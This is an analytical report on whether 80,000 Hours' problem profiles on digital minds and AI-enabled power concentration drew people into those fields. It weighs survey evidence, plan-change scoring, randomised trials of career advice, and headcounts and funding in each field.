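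Even the strict test shows only what one employer would have done. Someone placed this way may have been working on the same problem at another organisation, in which case the field gained nobody. Or the job might otherwise have gone to a different newcomer, so the field would have gained one person either way. If the number of posts is fixed, better applicants may improve the field's work, but they don't make the field larger.

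It is also hard to tell from these counts which problems people went to work on. 80,000 Hours breaks its job-board placements down by employer, and the nearest thing to a breakdown by problem is in its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Since the organisation's turn to AGI in spring 2025, roughly 88% of the board's users have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. Digital minds and power concentration would fall within the 88%, along with everything else to do with AI.

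An earlier figure, from a page for donors, is that 80,000 Hours counted around 240,000 clicks on AI safety and policy roles in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total if both counts cover the same months. This isn't directly comparable with the later 88%, because the 25% counts clicks and the 88% counts people, and "relevant to transformative AI" is probably a wider category. The board had also begun to display AI roles more prominently, so part of any increase may reflect what people were shown rather than a change in their interests.

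### What people say influenced them

Surveys of the effective altruism movement make 80,000 Hours look very influential. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important for getting them involved, a larger share than for any other answer. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. The 2022 figures were almost the same, at 58% and 31%.

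Those questions are about joining a movement and being useful in it. Someone could credit 80,000 Hours for both and still have chosen digital minds because of a seminar. The survey also misses everyone who read the website but never joined the movement.

Coefficient Giving ran its own survey in 2020 and weighted the answers by how valuable it judged each respondent's career to be. 80,000 Hours did well on every question, but its exact position depended on the wording. It tied for the most mentioned factor when people wrote freely about what had increased their impact, ranked fourth when they named their top four factors, and came second when they divided credit among a list of factors that the funder supplied. Coefficient Giving ran a larger survey in 2023, but no public version of it exists.

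80,000 Hours also surveys its own users. In the 2022 survey, it asked which resources connected with effective altruism had most influenced respondents' careers, and 61% chose 80,000 Hours. How it recruited respondents explains much of this result. It promoted the survey in its newsletter and podcast, in a banner on its website, and in ads on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. It emailed everyone it had advised and some of the applicants it had turned down. It also wrote to people it had already recorded as having changed their plans, and to users on an internal list who had credited it with helping them get a specific job. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected.

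A survey that people are more likely to answer if the advice changed their careers is fine for collecting stories, but the share of respondents who report a large effect is a poor guide to users in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read a career advice website and 1,000 of them change careers because of it. If half of those 1,000 fill in the survey, and one in 200 of the other readers do, the organisation gets 500 answers from people who changed careers and 495 from everyone else. About half the respondents would report a career change because of the website, compared with 1% of all readers.

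The annual appeal encourages the same imbalance, because people who were never helped have little reason to spend ten minutes responding. In one forum post, 80,000 Hours asked readers to "tell us if we’ve helped you have a larger social impact", though it also invited complaints.

Of the 2022 respondents, 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours. Many answers to the most useful question here, how people first heard of the organisation, are missing, possibly because of a software glitch.

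### Scoring a changed plan

For years 80,000 Hours tried to go beyond such surveys by judging each case. Its "plan change" system counted people who told the organisation that they had changed their career plans because of it and expected to have more impact as a result. According to notes to its 2018 review, staff then sorted the cases into buckets worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much good it would add. Two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 totalled 21 points. A change rated 100 might be someone becoming an AI strategy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. For the highest-rated cases, staff interviewed the person and asked organisations in the field to estimate the person's value.

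Some of the published cases seem to show the effect a listing is supposed to have. Carina Prunkl was finishing a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and expected to stay in the philosophy of physics. Reading 80,000 Hours made her aware of AI governance. She applied for advice, which pointed her to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, where she went on to work on the ethics and governance of AI. A New Zealand official identified as Caleb W had committed himself to reducing existential risk before he asked for advice. He put the chance that he would otherwise be on the same path at under 50%, but the alternative he had in mind was mostly a less prestigious degree aimed at the same goal. Both cases count as plan changes, but only Prunkl's shows someone taking up a new problem.

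80,000 Hours also observed that almost all of its most valuable cases had involved contact in person, either with its staff or with the wider movement, typically after several years of reading. If that's right, an article on its own rarely recruits anyone. But 80,000 Hours was much more likely to hear about people it had met, so it could easily have missed a reader in another country who changed the subject of a doctorate after reading a profile.

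#### How the scores came apart

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people who made the top-rated career changes in the 2018 review more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that some of them gave the organisation a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five changes previously rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard. 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes", especially among people with ties to effective altruism, who often get help elsewhere in the movement.

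Ratings also drifted, because the standard for a 10 seems to have risen over time. When the organisation had only made a change happen sooner, it hadn't properly subtracted what the person would have learned in the meantime. In 2019 it then spent about a year of one person's full-time work building two replacements, one a deep investigation of the few most valuable changes and the other a quicker system with explicit criteria.

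The replacements produced smaller numbers. For the year to November 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) recorded 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 under the criteria. It also lowered its estimate of results per staff member for 2018–2019 by 20% and raised the one for 2016–2017, so figures that donors had already seen were still changing years later. By the end of 2022 it had tracked 604 plan changes in total, and guessed that the real number was close to 2,000. High Impact Professionals, another adviser, recently removed a small number of career transitions from its totals because they had never happened.

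#### Who gets the credit?

Better interviewing wouldn't settle how to divide credit when two groups help the same person. In its 2018 notes, 80,000 Hours imagined Sally, whose change of plan is worth 50 units of good. Group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one hour. If she needed both, each can truthfully claim that she wouldn't have changed her plan without it, so the two groups claim 100 units between them. If either group alone would have been enough, neither made a counterfactual difference, so neither can claim any of the 50 units.

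Cases like Sally's are common in the newer AI problems. A philosopher might need both Fenwick's profile, to take digital minds seriously, and a grant, to afford to work on them. The adviser and the funder could then each take full credit for her work. Neither document would get credit for a student who read the coups paper but would otherwise have found the power concentration profile a month later. 80,000 Hours said it had considered other ways of sharing credit and that each had major complications of its own.

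### Does pushing harder move more people?

*80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, a forum discussion of the review, quotes 80,000 Hours' estimates of its impact per full-time adviser, which were 10.5 for 2017, 3.6 for 2018 and 4.0 for 2019, in units the organisation devised for the purpose. It also quotes the organisation's guesses about why 2017 was higher. One is that advisers that year encouraged AI safety work more forcefully, which may have changed more plans and probably pushed some people too hard. The others are a growing audience, an unusually good adviser and some popular new articles. The estimates don't show how much each factor contributed, but this is still the nearest thing in the organisation's records to a test of whether promoting one problem more strongly moves more people towards it.

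There is better evidence that promotion changes what readers believe, sometimes more than intended. In early 2020 a staff member informally asked several highly engaged members of the movement how 80,000 Hours ranked its priorities, then asked the staff the same question. The outsiders thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, than it did. An earlier post about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had also left a much stronger impression than the organisation intended. Readers seem to remember the ranking and forget the qualifications. If so, more of them may remember that power concentration was labelled "highest priority" than that most people were advised not to work on it.

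### Two experiments

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking people who used a service what it did for them. However, Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, ran two randomised trials. One tested a careers call of about an hour, much like those 80,000 Hours offers, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. Half the applicants got the service, and the rest got an email apologising that it wasn't available.

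| | Calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited to take part | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course, 42 finished it |

Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, the career steps they had taken, and how much good they now expected to do. The people offered calls reported taking more career steps. The share who had found a new role that they thought would help them have an impact for animals was about ten percentage points higher than in the control group. The people offered the course reported more changes to their plans. The team also looked participants up on LinkedIn between seven and a half and 13 months after they applied, and considered those results promising too.

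The trials didn't settle the question. A larger share of the control group dropped out of the follow-up, so the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. A commenter who had discussed the studies with the team doubted that anyone could be confident the services had worked at all, and recommended following more people through LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on their answering a survey.

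The trials were also small for detecting an effect of advice. If 20% of a control group and 30% of the people advised found a new role, a trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the trial of calls had fewer than 70.

Neither service had a clear effect on attitudes, including views about which causes deserve priority. The team wasn't too worried, since someone can have more impact without changing their mind. But this is the most relevant result for listings, and it is disappointing, because a listing tries to change people's minds about which problem to work on. These applicants already cared about animals, so their attitudes may have had little room to change, and a reader who has never thought about digital minds could be easier to persuade. Nobody has run a trial to test this.

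### Asking people who have already arrived

Another approach is to ask people who have entered a field how they got there. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, came closer to this than most when it asked the 63 scholars starting its winter 2023–24 programme what they would most likely be doing if the programme didn't exist. About 24% would have been doing independent AI alignment research without a mentor, 13% the same with a mentor, 21% working at a technology company on something else, and 13% taking classes. So perhaps a third or more were already in the field in some sense, and the programme was improving their work more than recruiting them.

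This is a better question than "did we help you?" because it offers specific alternatives and MATS asked it before the scholars had reason to feel grateful. But the answers cover only one winter and only the people MATS accepted.

Later follow-ups are weaker. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who responded (46%), 78% were working on alignment. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. A third-quarter 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. When MATS asked what the fellowship had done for them, the most common answers were better research skills and a stronger CV. These answers don't show what first drew them to AI safety.

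### How ten people can disappear

Suppose a field has 40 people, roughly the size both profiles describe, and a listing brings in ten more within a year. The field has grown by 25%, and the newcomers can write papers, review drafts and eventually supervise students.

The same ten people would be hard to detect in the adviser's totals. If all of them came through the job board and reported it, they would make up 7% of the 142 placements known for 2024, or a little over 2% if the true number of placements was three times higher. If they had all booked calls instead, they would make up under 1% of the year's 1,317 calls. Ten more placements wouldn't stand out, because a count of about 142 would typically vary by about 12 from one year to the next through chance alone.

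A listing's effect might show up in the field's own records. Suppose that eight people normally join each year, and that a listing draws in ten more, for a total of 18. Without the listing, 18 or more people would join by chance only about once in 600 years. If the listing drew in three people instead, the total would be 11, and at least that many would join by chance in nearly one year in five. Counting entrants can therefore reveal a big jump in a small field, whatever its cause, but will miss a modest one.

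The delay between receiving advice and changing plans makes the effect of that advice harder to measure. 80,000 Hours estimates that one to four years pass between the main year in which someone uses its services and their change of plan. On that estimate, most of the changes prompted by the September 2024 digital minds profile would fall between late 2025 and late 2028. Changes prompted by the full power concentration profile, published in December 2025, would hardly have begun by October 2026.

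### Designs that could isolate a listing

The easiest design is to ask people where they came across the problem when they apply for something. 80,000 Hours asked a similar question about itself early on. Its *Coaching Applications Analysis* shows about 80 answers to "How did you hear about us?", of which Google searches were the most common at 13, with friends and the effective altruism community tied at 11. For a listing, the question would have to be about the problem instead. A funder or fellowship could ask applicants when and where they first read about digital minds, what they were planning at the time, and what they would do this year if they were turned down.

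The form should go to everyone who applies, since rejected applicants may have been drawn in too. It should also ask for an answer in the applicant's own words before showing a list, because 80,000 Hours' ranking in the 2020 survey changed with the question format. Memory would still be a problem, since four of the 22 people with a plan change rated 10 in 2018 couldn't remember how they had first found 80,000 Hours. Applicants might also name 80,000 Hours because they guess that a funder close to it would like that answer. In a field that gains only ten or 20 people a year, a researcher could interview every newcomer.

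A matched comparison with unlisted problems, like the one in the study of scientific prizes, would account for growth that would have happened anyway. Similar fields are hard to find because the problems 80,000 Hours leaves out usually differ from those it includes in ways that also affect growth. The comparison would also overstate the effect of listing if the listed field had drawn some of its recruits from the unlisted one.

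The July 2026 change to 80,000 Hours' job board would be easier to study. The organisation stopped posting mid-career and senior vacancies in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept posting junior ones. Employers in those areas could report what share of their strong candidates came from the board before and after the change, for both kinds of job. If the share fell for the more senior jobs but not for junior ones, that would be good evidence that the postings had mattered. The test would be imperfect because 80,000 Hours slightly widened its criteria for junior roles at the same time and began to link more prominently to other job boards. It would also measure the effect of advertising a vacancy, which is a more direct influence than ranking a problem.

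If a listing draws people, visits to the profile, requests for advice on the problem and applications to funders should rise soon after publication, in roughly that order. For power concentration, the dates to check are April 2025, when the short profile came out; June, when the problem moved up the list; and December, when the full profile came out. A rise after each date would be less likely to be a coincidence than a single rise.

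The profile's share of all visits would be a better measure than total traffic, because visits to the whole site fell when 80,000 Hours cut its advertising in the second half of 2025, between the second and third of those dates. Application dates can also mislead, because applicants tend to apply close to a deadline whatever they have been reading, and the deadline on Forethought's form fell several weeks after the full power concentration profile appeared.

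The strongest design would borrow from the animal advocacy trials and use the newsletter. 80,000 Hours could send an issue about digital minds to a random half of its subscribers (about 280,000 people at the end of 2024) and something else to the rest. With subscribers' consent, it could later check who had applied for a grant or fellowship on the subject. Suppose 14 applicants came from the half that got the issue and four from the other half. If the issue had no effect, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Some people in the second half would find the profile anyway, so the trial would understate the profile's full effect, and matching subscribers to applicants would require funders' cooperation. But no one would get an apologetic email, and the trial could detect ten extra applicants among more than half a million subscribers.

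## How has digital minds research grown since the listing?

When Fenwick's profile came out on 11 September 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people who focused on the most useful questions about digital minds. The field has since gained employers, a dedicated source of funding, and its first courses and fellowships for newcomers. It is much less clear how many more people now do this work for a living, or whether the listing contributed to the field's growth.

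### How many people are there now?

The most recent public estimate appears to be from January 2026, when Birnbaum guessed that fewer than 50 people worked on digital minds full time. In mid-2025, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy put the number at a few dozen. Neither estimate came with a list of names. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), more than 20 times Birnbaum's estimate for digital minds.

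Birnbaum's and Fenwick's figures don't show whether the field has grown. Fenwick was counting people who focused on the most useful questions, whether or not they did so full time. "A few dozen" also covers a wide range. The field could have nearly doubled, from 25 people in 2024 to 49 in January 2026, or shrunk by a quarter, from 48 to 36.

How much the field has grown also depends on who counts as part of it. The Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), a nonprofit that helps build the field, says it is growing rapidly but is hard to map. In its review of 2025, PRISM says the researchers are spread across philosophy, neuroscience, computer science and AI safety, and often don't know about similar work elsewhere. PRISM's *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness* is a first attempt at a directory, and PRISM asks readers to report anyone it has missed.

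The field and its funding both look much bigger under a looser definition. In May 2026 the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a new nonprofit, held an assembly with more than 50 speakers, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. That is more people than in Birnbaum's entire full-time field, though most of the speakers presumably have other main interests. The Astera Institute plans to spend at least $600 million over ten years on research into how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. That is about $60 million a year, many times the low millions that Birnbaum guessed for digital minds, but most of it will pay for neuroscience that would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a conscious machine.

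The best available estimate is therefore a few dozen full-time workers at the start of 2026, counting only people who work mainly on the moral status or welfare of AI systems. The number has probably risen a little since, because several fellowships have opened.

### What was there before September 2024?

Researchers had been working on digital minds for at least three years before the listing. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers minds that might get far more welfare than any human could from the same resources. One reason is that software is easy to copy, so digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans do over several centuries.

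By April 2024 Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had taken up a question from that paper in its *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, which asks whether the duration of a pain depends on clock time or on how long it seems to the sufferer. The two could differ enormously for a fast computer. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest in *Digital Minds*, the list from which Fenwick took his research questions, that a digital mind might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours.

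Fenwick could also draw on the 2023 report by 19 specialists on signs of consciousness in AI. He cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's argument for extending moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030, and practical suggestions from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, such as asking AI systems what they prefer. The Center for AI Safety, where Long was a fellow in 2023, described him as working on possible AI sentience and writing a paper about what language models can report about themselves.

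Fenwick called the field "small but growing" and expected interest to increase as AI systems became more embedded in people's lives, so 80,000 Hours was predicting growth before its listing could have caused any.

### From the report to the first jobs

The table gives the main events after the profile came out, with sizes where they are public.

| When | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Robert Long launched Eleos AI | Three people in November 2025 |
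| Autumn 2024 | Kyle Fish joined Anthropic | One job |
| January 2025 | Eleos held a workshop in Berkeley | About 30 people |
| Mid-2025 | Longview and two other funders invited applications | About $2.5 million of vetted work left unfunded |
| November 2025 | Eleos held its first conference | Unknown |
| April 2026 | New York University held a summit on nonhuman minds | About 80 people |
| May 2026 | Cambridge Digital Minds started an online course | 100 places a quarter |
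| August 2026 | Cambridge Digital Minds scheduled a week-long fellowship | 15 places |
| September 2026 | Eleos scheduled its second conference | Unknown |

The attendance figures come from different kinds of events, so they don't show a trend. Eleos invited about 30 of the field's leading thinkers to its workshop. The New York summit also covered the moral and legal status of nonhumans in general, so some of its 80 participants probably work on animals.

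*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), the field's best-known document, appeared 54 days after the profile. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. Long later said the paper's message to AI companies and policymakers was "you're allowed to work on this". Ten people wrote it, and they are very unlikely to have started after reading Fenwick's profile.

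Anthropic supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and then hired one of its contributors. According to a footnote in the paper, this person had worked on it at Eleos and joined Anthropic in autumn 2024, which fits Fish. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) put Anthropic's work at the top of its highlights. Anthropic had Eleos assess the welfare of Claude Opus 4 before release, let some models end distressing conversations, and planned to have some of its research fellows work on model welfare. As far as Long knows, the Claude assessment was the first that any company had officially commissioned. The assessment gave Eleos, then only a few months old, a serious and possibly paying client, and showed other researchers that a company would act on their results.

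Several organisations have taken up digital minds since the listing. The company Conscium gave PRISM its first funding, and AI for Animals renamed itself Sentient Futures and widened its remit to include digital minds. The Digital Minds Newsletter for early 2026 reports two more: Cameron Berg's Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Lucius Caviola's Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies how society should respond. But the Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025, so counting only the new organisations overstates the growth.

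### Money, and people to spend it on

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund issued what Caviola and colleagues call the first large-scale funding call specifically for digital minds research. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* offered research fellowships to people with doctorates and seed grants to anyone starting an organisation. Its *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered people changing careers a living stipend and possible help with computing. Applications closed on 9 July 2025, ten months after the profile came out.

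The results of that funding round are mostly private. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* advertised about $2.5 million of vetted but unfunded projects from the round, and offered details of grantees only on request. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, $2.5 million would pay 25 people for a year, which is at least half of Birnbaum's figure for people working full-time in the field. It isn't clear how many people applied, how many won awards, or how much the three funders spent.

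Longview calls talent its "top bottleneck" even though it has a queue of projects it can't pay for. Long said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Eleos, too, was probably shortest of talent, though it also needed money. He was "heartbroken" by how many talented people it turned away because nobody had time to supervise them. Eleos could be short of talent and still turn talented people away if the shortage is of people who can lead work that has no established method. Long wants someone philosophical enough to know which tests of a model would make sense and technical enough to start building them. A listing mostly attracts people who would need supervision before they could do that.

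Longview opened another round in 2026. It was more interested than before in how society should respond to AI systems that seem to matter morally, and it wanted more work on valence and preferences. The Future Impact Group, which pays fellows a stipend to work with researchers for 3 to 12 months, joined Longview in running the career fellowships. Caviola and colleagues write that Good Ventures, a foundation that takes recommendations from Coefficient Giving, also "appears now open" to funding the subject.

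That last change suggests that Good Ventures had been unwilling before. In AI safety, the listing and Coefficient Giving's interest came at about the same time, but in digital minds the listing came at least a year before Coefficient Giving's recommendations could bring in Good Ventures' money. Any rush of newcomers between late 2024 and late 2025 would therefore be slightly easier to attribute to the listing. The estimates show no sign of one, but there were also very few jobs for newcomers to take.

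### Training begins in 2026

In September 2024, a newcomer to digital minds research had a reading list and some names to contact. By autumn 2026, there were several organised programmes. PRISM and Cambridge Digital Minds offer an eight-week online course to 100 people each quarter, and anyone can study the material on their own. The Cambridge fellowship had 15 funded places for people who wanted a career in the field, and paired each fellow with a mentor. A six-month scholarship from Neuromatch, a training organisation, funds part-time projects by early-career researchers.

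Established AI safety research programmes have also begun to include digital minds work. According to the June 2026 Digital Minds Newsletter, three senior people at Eleos were to mentor MATS fellows in the summer and autumn, and SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors for research projects, listed a project on open questions in AI welfare. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett (Eleos AI Research)* describes possible topics for Plunkett's fellows, such as when and why a model's reported preferences differ from those its choices reveal, or whether its reports about itself change over a long conversation.

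Over a full year, the online course would enrol 400 people, at least eight times Birnbaum's estimate of the whole full-time field. If one in 20 went on to full-time work, the field would gain 20 people a year. They would need jobs, and in June Eleos was advertising for research scientists and a head of operations, both in Berkeley. Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts in early 2026 about how to govern digital minds and concluded that this part of the field still had few organisations, few jobs and no talent pipeline.

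All this happened at least 18 months after the profile appeared, which fits 80,000 Hours' estimate that people take one to four years to change their plans. But a training programme shows only that its organisers expect applicants, and the organisers were already in the field. We would have to ask the applicants to learn whether the listing influenced them.

### Who got the new jobs?

Few enough people have recently joined digital minds research that we can consider them one at a time. Several have publicly described how they came to the field, or others have described it.

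Long had worked on AI sentience for years before he started Eleos. Patrick Butlin, now its senior research lead, co-wrote the 2023 consciousness report and the research questions in Fenwick's profile, so he was one of Fenwick's sources. Fish had trained in a different field and worked on a vaccine. Long says Fish read a lot, contacted people and was soon among those who had thought most about applied AI welfare. Fish had worked at Eleos by autumn 2024, too early for the profile to have been what drew him to the field.

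Rosie Campbell, the managing director of Eleos, is the closest example of someone who moved into the field after the listing. She came from AI policy and the testing of AI models, and Long says she didn't know much about AI welfare at first. She wrote about it, talked to him and joined. Larissa Schiavo came to work on communications and events. Kathleen Finlinson, who helped start Eleos, had forecast AI progress and spent a long time in a Zen monastery. Plunkett, the chief scientist, was a postdoctoral researcher and an Anthropic fellow before Eleos hired him.

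Long didn't mention the listing in any of these stories, although he told them on 80,000 Hours' own podcast and the host had mentioned the profile at the start of the interview, about three hours earlier. His omission is weak evidence that the listing had no influence, because the host had asked what aspiring researchers could learn from these careers, not what had first interested anyone in the subject. Campbell could have read Fenwick before she talked to Long.

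The cases are also a biased sample. New organisations hire experienced people first, and somebody who changed course after reading the profile in 2024 would probably be a student or a fellow now. Still, the cases limit how much the listing can have contributed so far, because most of the people who built the field's new organisations were already working on AI consciousness or nearby subjects. Butlin's move to Eleos, for example, did not add a researcher to the field.

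Many of the field's leaders came from AI safety, animal welfare or the philosophy of mind, and changed their focus as digital minds became a subject in its own right. This roughly fits Myers' study of biomedical scientists, which found that people mostly move to topics close to their earlier work.

### Did anyone come because of the listing?

As of 7 October 2026, there was no known count of people who entered the field because of the listing, and no known public account by a researcher who named the profile as the reason. Applications to the funders and fellowships may include such accounts, but none of those organisations is known to have published an analysis of them.

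One reading guide for newcomers to the field lists the profile fourth among the 14 items in its longer introduction, but not among the three suggested for a reader's first hour or two. People using the guide are already curious about the field, so the profile's inclusion is better evidence that people use it to orient themselves than that it attracts them.

The podcast is more promising as evidence of influence, but it doesn't show influence either. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long on 18 and 19 November 2025. She introduced the subject by saying that her own interest, that of many listeners and the framing of 80,000 Hours' profile all came from the worry that people might build conscious systems into the economy and exploit them. She didn't say that the profile had given her this worry. She also disclosed that she was a good friend of Long's and on the board of Eleos. If 80,000 Hours has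 helped the field, some of that help has come through a few personal ties that would exist without a listing.

In his reply, Long said that he used to think about the problem mainly through the comparison with factory farming, which Fenwick also makes, and that he still finds it useful. He now puts more weight on helping people avoid confused or rash decisions while AI is changing quickly, partly because developers have far more control over what an AI system wants than farmers have over animals. He apparently held the profile's view before it was published and has since moved on from it. This is what one would expect if the profile had summarised the field's thinking without doing much to direct it.

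### What else explains the growth?

The timing of events in late 2024 strongly suggests that their causes predate the listing, above all the small existing network of researchers and Anthropic's willingness to back it. Eleos launched within weeks of the listing, Fish moved to Anthropic in the same season, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* was probably well under way by then.

Laboratory interest remains the best single explanation for the field's growth in 2025. Anthropic created a job in the field, became a client for its research and gave it a subject to study, and other funders noticed. When Longview announced its call for applications, it noted that 22 of the 123 pages of Claude 4's model card dealt with the model's potential moral status. Zach Freitas-Groff, the economist who runs Longview's programme, had thought for years that society might face important decisions about AI sentience,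 but until recently he had seen little to do beyond more philosophy. He was persuaded when he saw useful work to fund. From his account, a problem profile could conceivably have contributed to that change, but he was evidently aware of the subject long before September 2024.

The effect of public debate is harder to separate from that of the listing, because much of the debate took place in the same months. In 2025 newspapers began to report on users who had developed delusions about chatbots, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned about systems that merely seem conscious. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins declared Claude conscious after three days of conversation with it, and Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems have no experiences. Any of this might have prompted a student to apply for the Cambridge online course in the spring. Chatbots had also become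 much more convincing than LaMDA, the unreleased model that persuaded Blake Lemoine it was sentient in 2022, and anyone could now talk to them.

80,000 Hours' interviews are the most awkward rival explanation, because they would make the organisation influential but not the listing. Rodriguez had already interviewed Long at length, by her account about two years before the November 2025 recording and so well before the profile. She also interviewed Fish in 2025. In parts of the second Long interview, Long is practically recruiting. He describes the people he wants, suggests research projects that nobody has taken on, and urges listeners to email researchers. A listener who did so might never have seen the list of problems, or might have seen it years earlier, when the entry on artificial sentience was only a few paragraphs long.

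It is harder to tell from timing whether the listing drew the applicants of 2026. The listing's effects should start to appear from late 2025, but by then the field also had new funders, an assessment of every major Anthropic model, more interviews and much more press coverage, all of which could be drawing in the same people. Someone might have learned about the problem from the listing in 2024 and found a job through a fellowship two years later, but only the fellowship would appear on their CV.

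If the field had at least two dozen full-time workers in 2024 and fewer than 50 in January 2026, it gained no more than about 25 for any reason, unless many people left. Several of the known recruits were already in the field, and most students who responded to the profile would still have been studying. So the listing had probably added no more than a handful of full-time people by January 2026, and may have added none.

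The listing could have had a larger effect on the hundreds of people who have since applied for courses, fellowships and grants. The easiest way to find out would be to add a question to the online course's application form, since the course takes applications four times a year and every applicant would see it.

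## How has work on AI-enabled power concentration grown since the listing?

The newest estimate of how many people work on AI-enabled power concentration is also one of the lowest. In *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, a member of EuroSafeAI, one of the few groups working on the problem, guessed that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time. On its list page, 80,000 Hours describes power grabs as a new field with "only a handful of people" in it. In its profile of the wider problem, it gives a figure of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations, with fewer working full time.

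All three figures could be right. A power grab is only one of Hadshar's three routes to extreme power concentration, so fewer people should be working on it than on the whole problem. The list page still uses the name that 80,000 Hours dropped from the profile in 2025, so its "handful" may be older than the other two figures. The profile also counts people who work on the problem only part-time. If 12 people worked on it full time and another 24 spent a quarter of their time on it, the field would have 36 people but only 18 full-time equivalents.

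None of these counts clearly dates from before the listing. The profile's information on funding runs to September 2025, so its headcount is probably from about then, five months after the short profile came out and three months after the problem moved near the top of the list. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the field has grown, but it is clearly small. The 80,000 Hours career guide puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number for many other risks from AI "in the tens".

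### Who counts as part of the field?

80,000 Hours names six organisations that have studied the problem or are interested in it, which are Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. The EuroSafeAI writer names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself as the three that do most of the work on the problem. Only Forethought is on both lists. The lists probably differ mainly because 80,000 Hours includes organisations that are only interested in the problem, and because Apollo Research and Redwood Research work mainly on AI safety.

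The field is much larger if it includes people who study concentrated power without thinking much about very advanced AI. In November 2024, five months before the short profile, the European AI & Society Fund backed eight teams totaling 14 people to investigate market power in the AI industry, according to its *FAQ Global Fellowship Programme on AI & Market Power*. Adding these 14 fellows would more than double the EuroSafeAI writer's dozen, but they were studying the AI market as it was then.

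### The research came first

In her forum post, Hadshar named three works as the best so far on power concentration. The first to appear was *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, published in January 2025, about how people could lose influence bit by bit without anyone seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published in April, is about deliberate seizures of power. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is about what happens to citizens when the economy no longer needs their work.

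Davidson, who like Hadshar is a Forethought researcher, had come from another subject. In August 2025 AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him as someone who worked on how fast AI might take off and, "more recently", on coups. So the field's best-known researcher had changed topic before the profile existed, and it could not have prompted him. The profile's reading list includes three works that he wrote or co-wrote, and the profile also recommends a podcast episode on which he is the guest.

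Drago and Laine came from related fields. According to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, Drago had managed local election campaigns in North Carolina, then led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Laine had done AI safety research. They founded Workshop Labs to build AI models loyal to their individual users, and the company has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI company where both men now work. A headcount of the field could reasonably include or exclude them.

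The same is true of much of the technical work. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, led the main paper on law-following AI, which would matter even without the risk of a coup. Samuel Marks and colleagues' paper on finding hidden objectives in language models is on Hadshar's reading list because its audits could also uncover a secret loyalty, but it is equally about misaligned AI. Research on secret loyalties may be becoming its own speciality, since the EuroSafeAI writer links to a research agenda devoted to them.

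### Money and training

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. At $100,000 per researcher, the $4 million would pay 40 people for a year. 80,000 Hours thought the field had about that many people, so one round of grants could account for a lot of growth.

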